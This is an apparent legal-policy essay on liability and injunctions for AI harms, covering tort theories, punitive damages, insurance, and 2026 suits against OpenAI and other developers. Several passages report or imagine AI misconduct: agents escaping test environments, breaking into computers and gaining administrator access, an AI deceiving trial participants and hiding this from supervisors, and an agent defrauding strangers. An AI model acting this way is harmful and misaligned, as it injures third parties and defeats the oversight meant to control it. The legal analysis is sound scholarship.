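Most of the private suits against OpenAI also rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. Liability is strict if an item left the factory with a flaw that was not part of its design. If the design itself is dangerous, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, a test close to the Hand formula. Failure-to-warn claims also often depend on what the manufacturer should have known. Product liability is therefore less strict than its reputation suggests, which matters for chatbots because complaints about them mainly concern design and warnings.

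The claimant must also show that the AI system is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that the few relevant decisions mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. A year later, a federal judge in Florida took a different view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's death. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) says the ruling allowed that a chatbot may be a product, rather than merely a service or a form of expression. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that strict liability and negligence claims both survived in part. But the judge decided only whether the claims could proceed, and OpenAI still maintains in the Florida State University suits that ChatGPT is not a product.

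A separate form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts consider how great the danger is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Training a frontier model is uncommon and may become very dangerous. But courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't hold a manufacturer liable on this basis once it has sold the dangerous object. An accident during a developer's own testing is therefore a better candidate for this liability than misuse of a released model.

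### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the fullest defence of negligence in this setting in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). He favours negligence partly because it is broad enough to cover the developer's conduct at every stage. A frontier model can be a speaker, a tool or an agent, and it can do harm before anyone sells it. Product liability is hard to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, or to one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) a thief has copied.

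Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because it takes more account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. In the earlier invented example, the developer has spent $50 million on security and still faces a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss, a risk that costs the public $200 million on average. If the project would earn the company $150 million after all its expenses and give the public another $100 million in benefits it can't charge for, the total benefit of $250 million would exceed the risk.

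Suppose a developer has taken due care, and its project would earn it $150 million but cause an expected $200 million in harm. Under negligence, the developer would not have to pay for that harm, so it would go ahead. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it would abandon the project. If the project would also bring the public more than $50 million in benefits, it is worthwhile and negligence gives the better result. If the public benefit were only $20 million, strict liability would be right to stop it. The better rule therefore depends partly on how much of AI's benefit developers can collect for themselves.

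One of Ramakrishnan's two proposed changes to negligence law would widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. For example, an agent told to make money might trick strangers out of their savings. A human who did this would be committing fraud, but the developer was at most careless, and its carelessness caused purely economic loss. Under the wider duty, the victims could recover from the developer if it was careless.

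Ramakrishnan's other proposal is a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on its first drive, a jury may infer a defect even though nobody can identify the faulty part. He would similarly let a claimant reach the jury, without further evidence of breach, when a model's behaviour resembles an intentional wrong or crime, or clearly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

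This would help most when agents break into other people's computers, where the behaviour is plainly wrong but its cause is unclear. It would help less when a model accurately answers a murderer's question, because the parties would still disagree about whether the model had malfunctioned.

### Whether liability discourages the search for risks

Ramakrishnan himself raises one of the most serious objections to relying on liability. A developer that looks for dangers creates evidence that a claimant can later use against it, so fear of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look, or not to disclose what it finds. Society currently depends on these companies to discover most of the risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

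In the Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, perhaps the most damaging allegation against OpenAI is that its own system and staff had noticed the danger. A competitor that never examined its users' conversations would not have faced that allegation, but it would also have had no chance of preventing the attack.

One reply is that ignorance can be negligent. Courts judge a company by what it should have known as well as what it knew, so a developer that skips a standard test for dangerous capabilities takes a legal risk. This reply is weaker for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, since a claimant can hardly blame a company for not using a test that did not exist.

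Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm regardless of what it knew, so ignorance no longer protects it, and finding a danger early gives it a chance to avoid paying damages. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that only strict liability encourages companies to look for new safety methods, because negligence law requires them only to adopt established ones. But internal findings could still help a claimant prove causation or win a larger award, so a developer would have some reason not to write them down.

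Ramakrishnan's own solution is regulation under which officials or independent experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks. This meets the objection more directly because the developer no longer chooses whether to investigate. Legislators could also keep some findings out of lawsuits. American law already bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate with the investigators. But injured people then lose some of the best evidence for their claims.

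### Tort law at the centre or in a supporting role

Weil wrote his article in reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who see tort law as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterwards. They value its flexibility, since courts can judge each case on its facts without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. Many courts in different states would also be harder for an industry to capture than one agency. But if they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation.

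Their reasons include the problems of causation and loss described above, the delays and settlements that keep courts from clarifying the law, and the fact that damages cannot deter losses beyond what a company can pay.

Weil argues on economic grounds that developers expose the public to dangers without paying for the harm, and that liability makes them pay. Regulators must estimate the risk in advance, knowing less than the companies, and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. A jury decides after the harm, when it can see how a particular system failed. Weil also thinks courts would find strict liability easier to apply than negligence, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. He would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward developers for benefits they can't charge for, rather than let them impose risks on other people.

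Weil accepts that judges may develop the law too slowly. He wants legislatures to establish strict liability in advance, because the expectation of having to pay changes a company's behaviour. He also concedes that liability has gaps. If one developer publishes a model that helps a rival catch up, and the competitive pressure leads a third to rush out something dangerous, no court would hold the first developer responsible. Governments may also need to help protect models from foreign states' hackers, because a private company could not keep them out however much it feared a lawsuit.

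Both sides therefore want legislation and a continuing role for courts. They disagree mainly about catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues want rules in place before a catastrophe happens, while Weil thinks courts can act on smaller harms that come first. Weil's answer depends on those smaller harms occurring and on a court being able to interpret them correctly.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

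Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond the claimant's loss, when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a far worse one. The aim is to deter catastrophes large enough to bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

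That sum fully charges the developer only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If it might not have happened, the award has to be larger to make up for the occasions on which the developer pays nothing. Suppose a project has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss:

$10 trillion × 1/100,000 = $100 million

The developer should therefore expect to pay $100 million for taking the risk. If a related but smaller harm, with a 1-in-100 chance of occurring, is the only event that will bring the developer to court, the award must be a hundred times as large:

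$100 million ÷ 1/100 = $10 billion

Before the project starts, a 1% chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer an average of $100 million, which equals the risk it imposes on everyone else. But the right award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were one in a million, the award should be $1 billion, and a jury would have no history of such catastrophes to help it decide which figure is right. Weil replies that regulators face the same uncertainty and have to make their estimates earlier.

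Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. Courts traditionally award them only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which would exclude most AI accidents. Weil believes state courts or legislatures could relax this requirement, but they cannot override the federal Constitution's limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. If the smaller harm in the example cost its victims $50 million, a punitive award of nine times that would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of what the calculation requires.

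Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, and several of the justices considered the harm the defendant's scheme might have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that this meant potential harm to the claimant, and that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the case, so Weil's full award would probably require a change in constitutional doctrine.

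Even without that obstacle, the method could fail to reduce the most serious risk. Weil acknowledges that small accidents may never occur before a large one, and that the cheapest way to prevent them may do little to prevent catastrophes. For example, a developer could train a model to stop misbehaving in the ways that lead to lawsuits without removing the underlying danger.

### What insurers will cover

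Weil also proposes that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A cautious insurer would examine the model before agreeing to cover it. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance, although an insurer rather than an official would make the judgement.

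It's doubtful that insurers could cover the damages from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic publicly filed the registration statement for its share offering on 26 October 2026, according to the research company Sacra. In it, Anthropic warns that such an incident may be too large for any single insurer to cover, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

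Companies selling shares have good reason to list every conceivable risk, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that warnings make up nearly a third of the filing. Still, the insurance warning is consistent with what insurers are doing. They are already drafting broad exclusions for AI, while selling some separate AI policies.

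Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover a $1.5 billion settlement of an ordinary copyright claim, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

If insurers won't cover a catastrophe, a requirement to insure against its full cost would prevent any developer without enormous reserves from deploying a dangerous model. Legislators could avoid this by requiring less cover, but the public would then bear the rest of the risk. The United States made that choice for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance and limited their liability. Weil argues against copying the Act for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would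 make an arbitrarily capable AI model safe. He argues that developers should keep the full liability so that they have a reason to learn how to make such models safe.

### The suits against OpenAI

The reported rulings in the wrongful-death and mass-shooting suits against OpenAI have so far been procedural, and none has decided whether the company must pay for a death. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve suits under one judge. The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. Lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October, which Bernard and Hendrix expect to join the same proceeding (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

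One of the new claimants, James Gates, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her in April because they thought the evidence was insufficient. Gates may still succeed, since a civil claimant only has to show that the alleged facts are more likely true than not, but he has to prove both the plan and the chatbot's part in it.

A federal court in California is hearing a separate suit against OpenAI over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025. The claims include defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because a similar one was under way in state court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he found substantial doubt that the state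 case would resolve the federal one.

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In the latest reported ruling, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed and set their release for 8 December, with some redactions (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The logs could matter a great deal to the claim that ChatGPT added to the danger. British Columbia has brought its own suit, seeking punitive damages and compensation that includes the cost of a new school (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

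In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argued in September that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The claimants then amended their complaints. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints too. If the judge agrees that there was no duty, the claimants will lose without a jury considering how careful OpenAI was.

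### The Munich ruling and the EU Product Liability Directive

In late May 2026, a Munich court went further on a narrower question, holding Google responsible for AI-generated answers above its search results that falsely linked two German publishers to fraud. According to *AI-jättarnas mörkaste vecka*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS, the court treated the answers as Google's own words rather than as links to other people's because Google's system had rewritten and combined information from elsewhere. Google is appealing. The ruling makes it harder for a company to blame its sources for its model's output, but it does not settle when a company must pay for violence that a user commits after a conversation with the model.

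The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. Each member state must write the new rules into its national law.

Under the Directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. To deal with opaque technology, the Directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and requires the court to presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This rule resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction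 doctrine, but goes further because the company loses unless it rebuts the presumption.

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it could apply to claims like those over ChatGPT and suicide. A company can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. This defence could matter for frontier AI, because some of its most worrying behaviour is new. The Directive's preamble says that information is not a product, which may lead to arguments over whether a harmful answer is a software defect or merely information.

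Only individuals can claim under the Directive, which excludes purely economic loss and damage to property used exclusively for business. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore need another route. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure for high-risk AI systems and created a presumption, in certain cases, that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an escaped agent disables a business's servers, the business still has to rely on the negligence law of the country concerned.

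## Court orders to change or stop AI development

An injunction can forbid a dangerous practice that a developer might otherwise consider worth the damages it expects to pay. During 2026, state attorneys general and four nonprofit organisations asked courts for orders that would change how OpenAI and its competitors build or sell AI models. Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without outside approval. By early December, there were no reports of a court granting or refusing any of these orders.

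### How a plaintiff gets an injunction

A judge can issue an injunction at three stages. A temporary restraining order lasts for days and keeps things as they are until the judge can hear both sides. A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, can last until the case ends. A permanent injunction follows a final judgment. The early orders are especially important for AI because a developer may release several models before a case comes to trial.

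The plaintiff needs standing, a recognised right to bring the claim. In federal court, the plaintiff must show that the defendant has injured them or is about to, and that the court can remedy or prevent the injury. State courts follow their own rules. A state attorney general usually doesn't need to show an injury, because the office sues on behalf of the public.

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the effect of Navy sonar training on whales. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money cannot make up for it.

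Most state courts apply a similar test. In a case published by the Vermont Judiciary, a man sought a restraining order against software updates that he thought would end four "autonomous presences". The court began from the rule that an applicant must give specific, sworn facts showing immediate and irreparable harm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) also refused Elon Musk's request to block the conversion of OpenAI, which he co-founded, to a for-profit structure, but offered him an early trial.

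The Supreme Court held in *Winter* that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. This is a problem for anyone who wants to stop AI development because it might end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, which a judge might not consider likely. Further break-ins by escaped agents are much easier to prove likely, since they have happened repeatedly, but the harm is often not irreparable because a company can pay for the damage. A plaintiff has a stronger case when the harm is likely and money can't undo it, as with the exposure of medical records.

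Public officials often find it easier to get an injunction. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a government is enforcing a law that expressly allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the court must compare the two harms. A developer facing an order to stop training would certainly argue that it would suffer such harm.

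Private plaintiffs in California, unlike the state, must normally post a bond before a preliminary injunction takes effect, to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves to have been wrong. Delaying a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so a nonprofit might persuade the court to grant an injunction but be unable to afford the bond.

The judge must also write an order that the company can follow. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. Lawyers often request injunctions in less detail than this. For example, Florida's June complaint against OpenAI seeks a permanent ban on "the acts and practices set forth above" that violate two Florida laws, and a judge could not simply copy those words into an order.

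After issuing an order, the court needs someone to check that the company obeys it. The plaintiff can do this, or the judge can require regular reports or appoint a monitor. The 2002 judgment that settled most of the federal antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts, who worked on site and could inspect the company's source code. A monitor at an AI developer would need similar access to test logs and unreleased models.

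If the monitor or plaintiff finds a breach, the court can hold the company in contempt. The plaintiff has to prove that the order was clear and that the company knew about it and disobeyed it. The judge can then impose a fine that grows every day until the company complies. An ambiguous order is hard to enforce through contempt, because judges usually interpret ambiguities in the defendant's favour.

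### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it could encourage self-harm and violence. The claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, permanent injunctions and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection statute.

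Florida's lawyers relied only on state law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim, but OpenAI moved the case to federal court. Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the litigation (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026)). In September, a federal judge sent the case back because her court lacked jurisdiction over the state's claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). Neither side had won anything on the merits by then.

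On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists the orders he wants. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval
- stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- stop collecting data from Florida children under 13 without first giving written notice of what it collects and how it uses the data
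- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn about its faults
- stop presenting ChatGPT as having human attributes that it lacks
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

Uthmeier wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", and he took much of his evidence from people at OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models unless it can make an extremely strong case that people can keep control of them.

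These statements are good evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger. They are weaker evidence that its next model will soon cause a particular harm, and none is an admission that OpenAI has broken Florida law. The people who made them were also arguing for rules that would bind every developer. An order against OpenAI alone might slow the company while its competitors carried on.

The development ban also fits poorly with the rest of Florida's case. The final orders Florida requests in its June complaint do not mention new models, and courts generally use a temporary order to protect the kind of relief they could grant at the end of a case. Judges also try to match an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff has proved. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, the obvious response is to correct the advertising or restrict children's access. Florida would need to explain why that deception justifies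 halting research on a model that nobody has advertised yet.

Uthmeier may not have to meet the usual test for urgent orders. He argues that under Florida's consumer protection statute the state needs only a "clear legal right" to relief, which it can establish by showing that it will probably win. If the judge agrees, Florida would not have to show that catastrophe is likely, but it would still have to connect the order to a violation of the statute.

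Three days before the motion, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but courts are wary of dismissing a request just because the defendant has stopped voluntarily, since it could start again the next day. In practice, the two sides differ over who decides when training resumes. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legal measures on technology, lists the motion as still under deliberation.

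### The October and November suits

On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the suits all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. The states also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

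These allegations concern a product that people already use. A court could respond by ordering age checks or different warnings without having to form a view about future models. But the eight judges may well disagree, and OpenAI has no simple way to combine the cases, because the procedure for doing so across states applies only in federal courts.

On 12 November, the nonprofits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund filed a much more ambitious suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They rely only on California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their models, have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, and "must be stopped".

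The nonprofits avoid the accusation that they are singling out one developer by suing five, but they have to prove a case against each. The four incidents at the start of their complaint, which include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police, all involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the rest of the opening consists of warnings by leaders of all five companies, but a court would still want to know what Google or Meta has done that is unlawful or unfair.

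California sued OpenAI alone on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on how OpenAI develops and tests models, so any order could more easily apply before a model is released. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI admits losing control of agents in testing, but no court has found that this was unlawful.

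California asks for injunctions and civil penalties. IBTimes UK reports that it also wants OpenAI to return money acquired through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The request for profits could matter more to the company than the penalties, though it may be hard to work out what OpenAI earned from running a poorly contained test.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | Main subject | Reported position |
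|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June; motion on 28 September | Five OpenAI companies and Altman | ChatGPT's safety and marketing; new models | Motion awaiting a decision |
| Eight states, separately | 14 October | OpenAI | Marketing and design of ChatGPT | No ruling on the claims |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Frontier AI development | No ruling on the claims |
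| California | 16 November | OpenAI | Containment, monitoring and safety statements | No ruling on the claims |

### What counts as a public nuisance

Traditional examples of a public nuisance are a blocked highway and a polluted river. In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Judges decide whether it is unreasonable partly by comparing the harm with the social value of the defendant's conduct.

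California argues that the social value of unsafe testing is too small to justify the danger to everyone with a computer on the internet. This wording favours the state, because few people would defend unsafe testing. A judge could just as well ask about the value of the research that the testing serves, which may include better defences against hackers. OpenAI would want the court to weigh the danger against all of those benefits. The state would answer that OpenAI could have obtained most of them with a more secure test environment.

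If the state wins, the usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal. The task is clear if the nuisance is a rubbish heap or a known weakness in OpenAI's test environment. But if the nuisance is the existence of powerful models that nobody fully understands, the only certain way to abate it may be to stop making them.

### How the Unfair Competition Law works

Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a plaintiff can seek an injunction against a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these grounds is enough. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so a plaintiff can use the UCL to seek an injunction over a breach of a statute that does not itself provide for one. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general need not prove that anyone believed the claim. "Unfair"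 is the vaguest of the three, and California's courts have not settled on one test for it in consumer cases.

Only public lawyers can collect the UCL's penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the judge decides what counts as one. If each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has reported were a single violation, two defendants would owe at most $400,000:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

But if the violation were a misleading safety statement that a million Californians read, and a court counted each reader as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. A California appeal court accepted this kind of count in 2022, when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

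Since California's voters restricted standing under the UCL in 2004, a private plaintiff can sue only if it has lost money or property as a result of the practice it challenges. This looks like a serious problem for a nonprofit that has never bought anything from the companies it is suing.

The best answer comes from *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that diverting staff in this way could count as losing money or property, as long as the organisation was responding to a threat to its mission and did not spend the time preparing its lawsuit. Heat Initiative, for example, could make a similar argument if it had diverted staff from other work to help families deal with a harmful chatbot.

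The argument is harder to extend to a model that does not yet exist. The developers will say that the nonprofits chose to campaign about AI and that no particular practice caused them a loss. A federal court would probably be even less receptive to the argument, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing" by devoting resources to opposing a policy. The nonprofits therefore have good reason to want their case to stay in state court.

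### Lead paint, opioids and the climate

Governments have sued whole industries for public nuisance before, and courts have disagreed about whether such problems are for courts to solve. The most encouraging precedent for California is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued three former makers of lead paint. The trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. The appeal court agreed that they had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children. But it found too little evidence of such promotion after 1950, so it limited the remedy to older houses and told the trial judge to recalculate the payment.

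The appeal court treated the fund as an ordinary equitable remedy, within a judge's power to prevent future harm. It also told the trial judge to hold a hearing on who should be the receiver, the person who manages the fund for the court. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, nearly two decades after the case began.

California can point to OpenAI's knowledge of the danger, as the cities did. However, the court in the lead paint case knew that the paint had to be found and then removed or contained, which did not require anyone to invent a safe form of it first.

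Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a much narrower view of nuisance law in *State v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). A trial judge had ordered the company to pay $465 million towards addressing the state's opioid crisis, because of how it marketed its painkillers. The Supreme Court reversed the order, holding that nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned that a manufacturer loses control of a product once it has sold it, and so cannot abate the harm. It also thought the trial judge had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature and the executive.

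The opioid ruling's reasoning about control helps OpenAI in some suits and hurts it in others. A company that provides a chatbot over the internet keeps much more control over its product than a drug manufacturer does, since it can change the model or close an account at any time. It has even more control over agents inside its own test environment. An Oklahoma judge could accept a nuisance claim about escaped agents without departing from the ruling, because the company had not sold the agents to anyone. The ruling's warning about judges making policy would still apply to an order that stopped development altogether.

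Ohio's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2024 by interpreting a statute. Two counties had won about $650 million from pharmacy chains to deal with the effects of opioids. In response to a question from a federal appeals court, the Ohio court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished such nuisance claims. The judges acknowledged the scale of the crisis but said that inventing a solution was beyond their authority. A state planning to sue over a released AI model has to check whether its own legislature has barred public nuisance claims in the same way.

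*American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) is the closest case to a request to stop AI development, because the plaintiffs wanted a court to limit an entire activity. Several states and New York City sued five power companies, asking for a cap on each company's carbon dioxide emissions, followed by annual reductions for at least ten years. The US Supreme Court held that federal judges could not set their own limits under judge-made federal law, because Congress had already given that task to the Environmental Protection Agency.

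The Court also said an agency was better placed to do the work because judges cannot commission scientific studies or invite comments from everyone a rule would affect. Judges must work from the evidence the parties give them, and different judges might set different limits for similar power plants.

The holding does not block the AI suits, because they rely on state law, which the Court left open, and Congress has not given any agency comparable power over the training of AI models. The lack of such an agency also weakens the practical argument, since a judge who declines to act is not leaving the work to a better-informed regulator. But the comparison of courts and agencies also applies to AI, and a judge setting an annual limit on AI capability would have even less agreed science to rely on than one setting a limit on carbon dioxide.

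California courts have applied a version of this argument to UCL claims. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a plaintiff sought an injunction to make nursing homes provide the minimum hours of care required by statute. An appeal court held that the trial judge could decline the case, partly because a health agency was better equipped to enforce the requirement and supervising the injunction would be too burdensome. Courts might also find it too burdensome to supervise an order that requires measuring the capabilities of five companies' AI models.

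### From a safety claim to an enforceable duty

A judge has much less to decide in a deception claim. The state identifies a statement, shows how a reasonable person would understand it and compares it with what the company was doing. Under Florida's statute, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. If a company has said how secure its test environment is, the court does not have to decide how secure it needs to be.

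California alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. If the state proves this, the court can forbid OpenAI to repeat the claims while they remain false. OpenAI would then risk contempt if it advertised constant monitoring but left agents unwatched overnight. The court could thus enforce a voluntary promise, at least for as long as the company keeps making it.

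Companies also make vaguer claims, which are harder to use against them in court. Florida objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". OpenAI could say that this expresses an aim, and no test log could prove it false. A company that switches to such wording also tells the public less about how it tests its models.

Deception law can also fail to protect the people most at risk. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on Hugging Face believing OpenAI's statements about containment. Attorneys general do not need to show that a victim relied on a statement, but if an order only required OpenAI to correct the statement, OpenAI could comply by publishing an accurate description of a weak test environment. To make OpenAI improve the environment, the court would also have to order safer conduct.

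The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek an order that requires better practices and regular outside assessments. A company that breaks the order faces penalties. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order. In September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

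### Three possible orders

How far a court can go depends on what it would have to measure. Some orders are very easy to check. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026) describes *Doe v. OpenAI*, in which a woman whose former boyfriend had stalked her asked a court to make OpenAI close his ChatGPT account, keep him from opening others and tell her if he tried. Records show whether an account is open, although a determined user could open another under a false name.

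Now suppose that a court has ruled against Alder, the invented developer with models good at breaking into computers, and is considering three orders.

The first forbids false claims about safety. Alder claims on its website that a person watches every test of its agents. The court-appointed monitor finds that nobody was on duty for 40 of the 1,000 hours of testing. The judge can find a breach from the website, staff records and test logs alone. But if Alder claims on its website that its models are "safe", the judge has to decide what readers take this to mean and how much danger is consistent with it.

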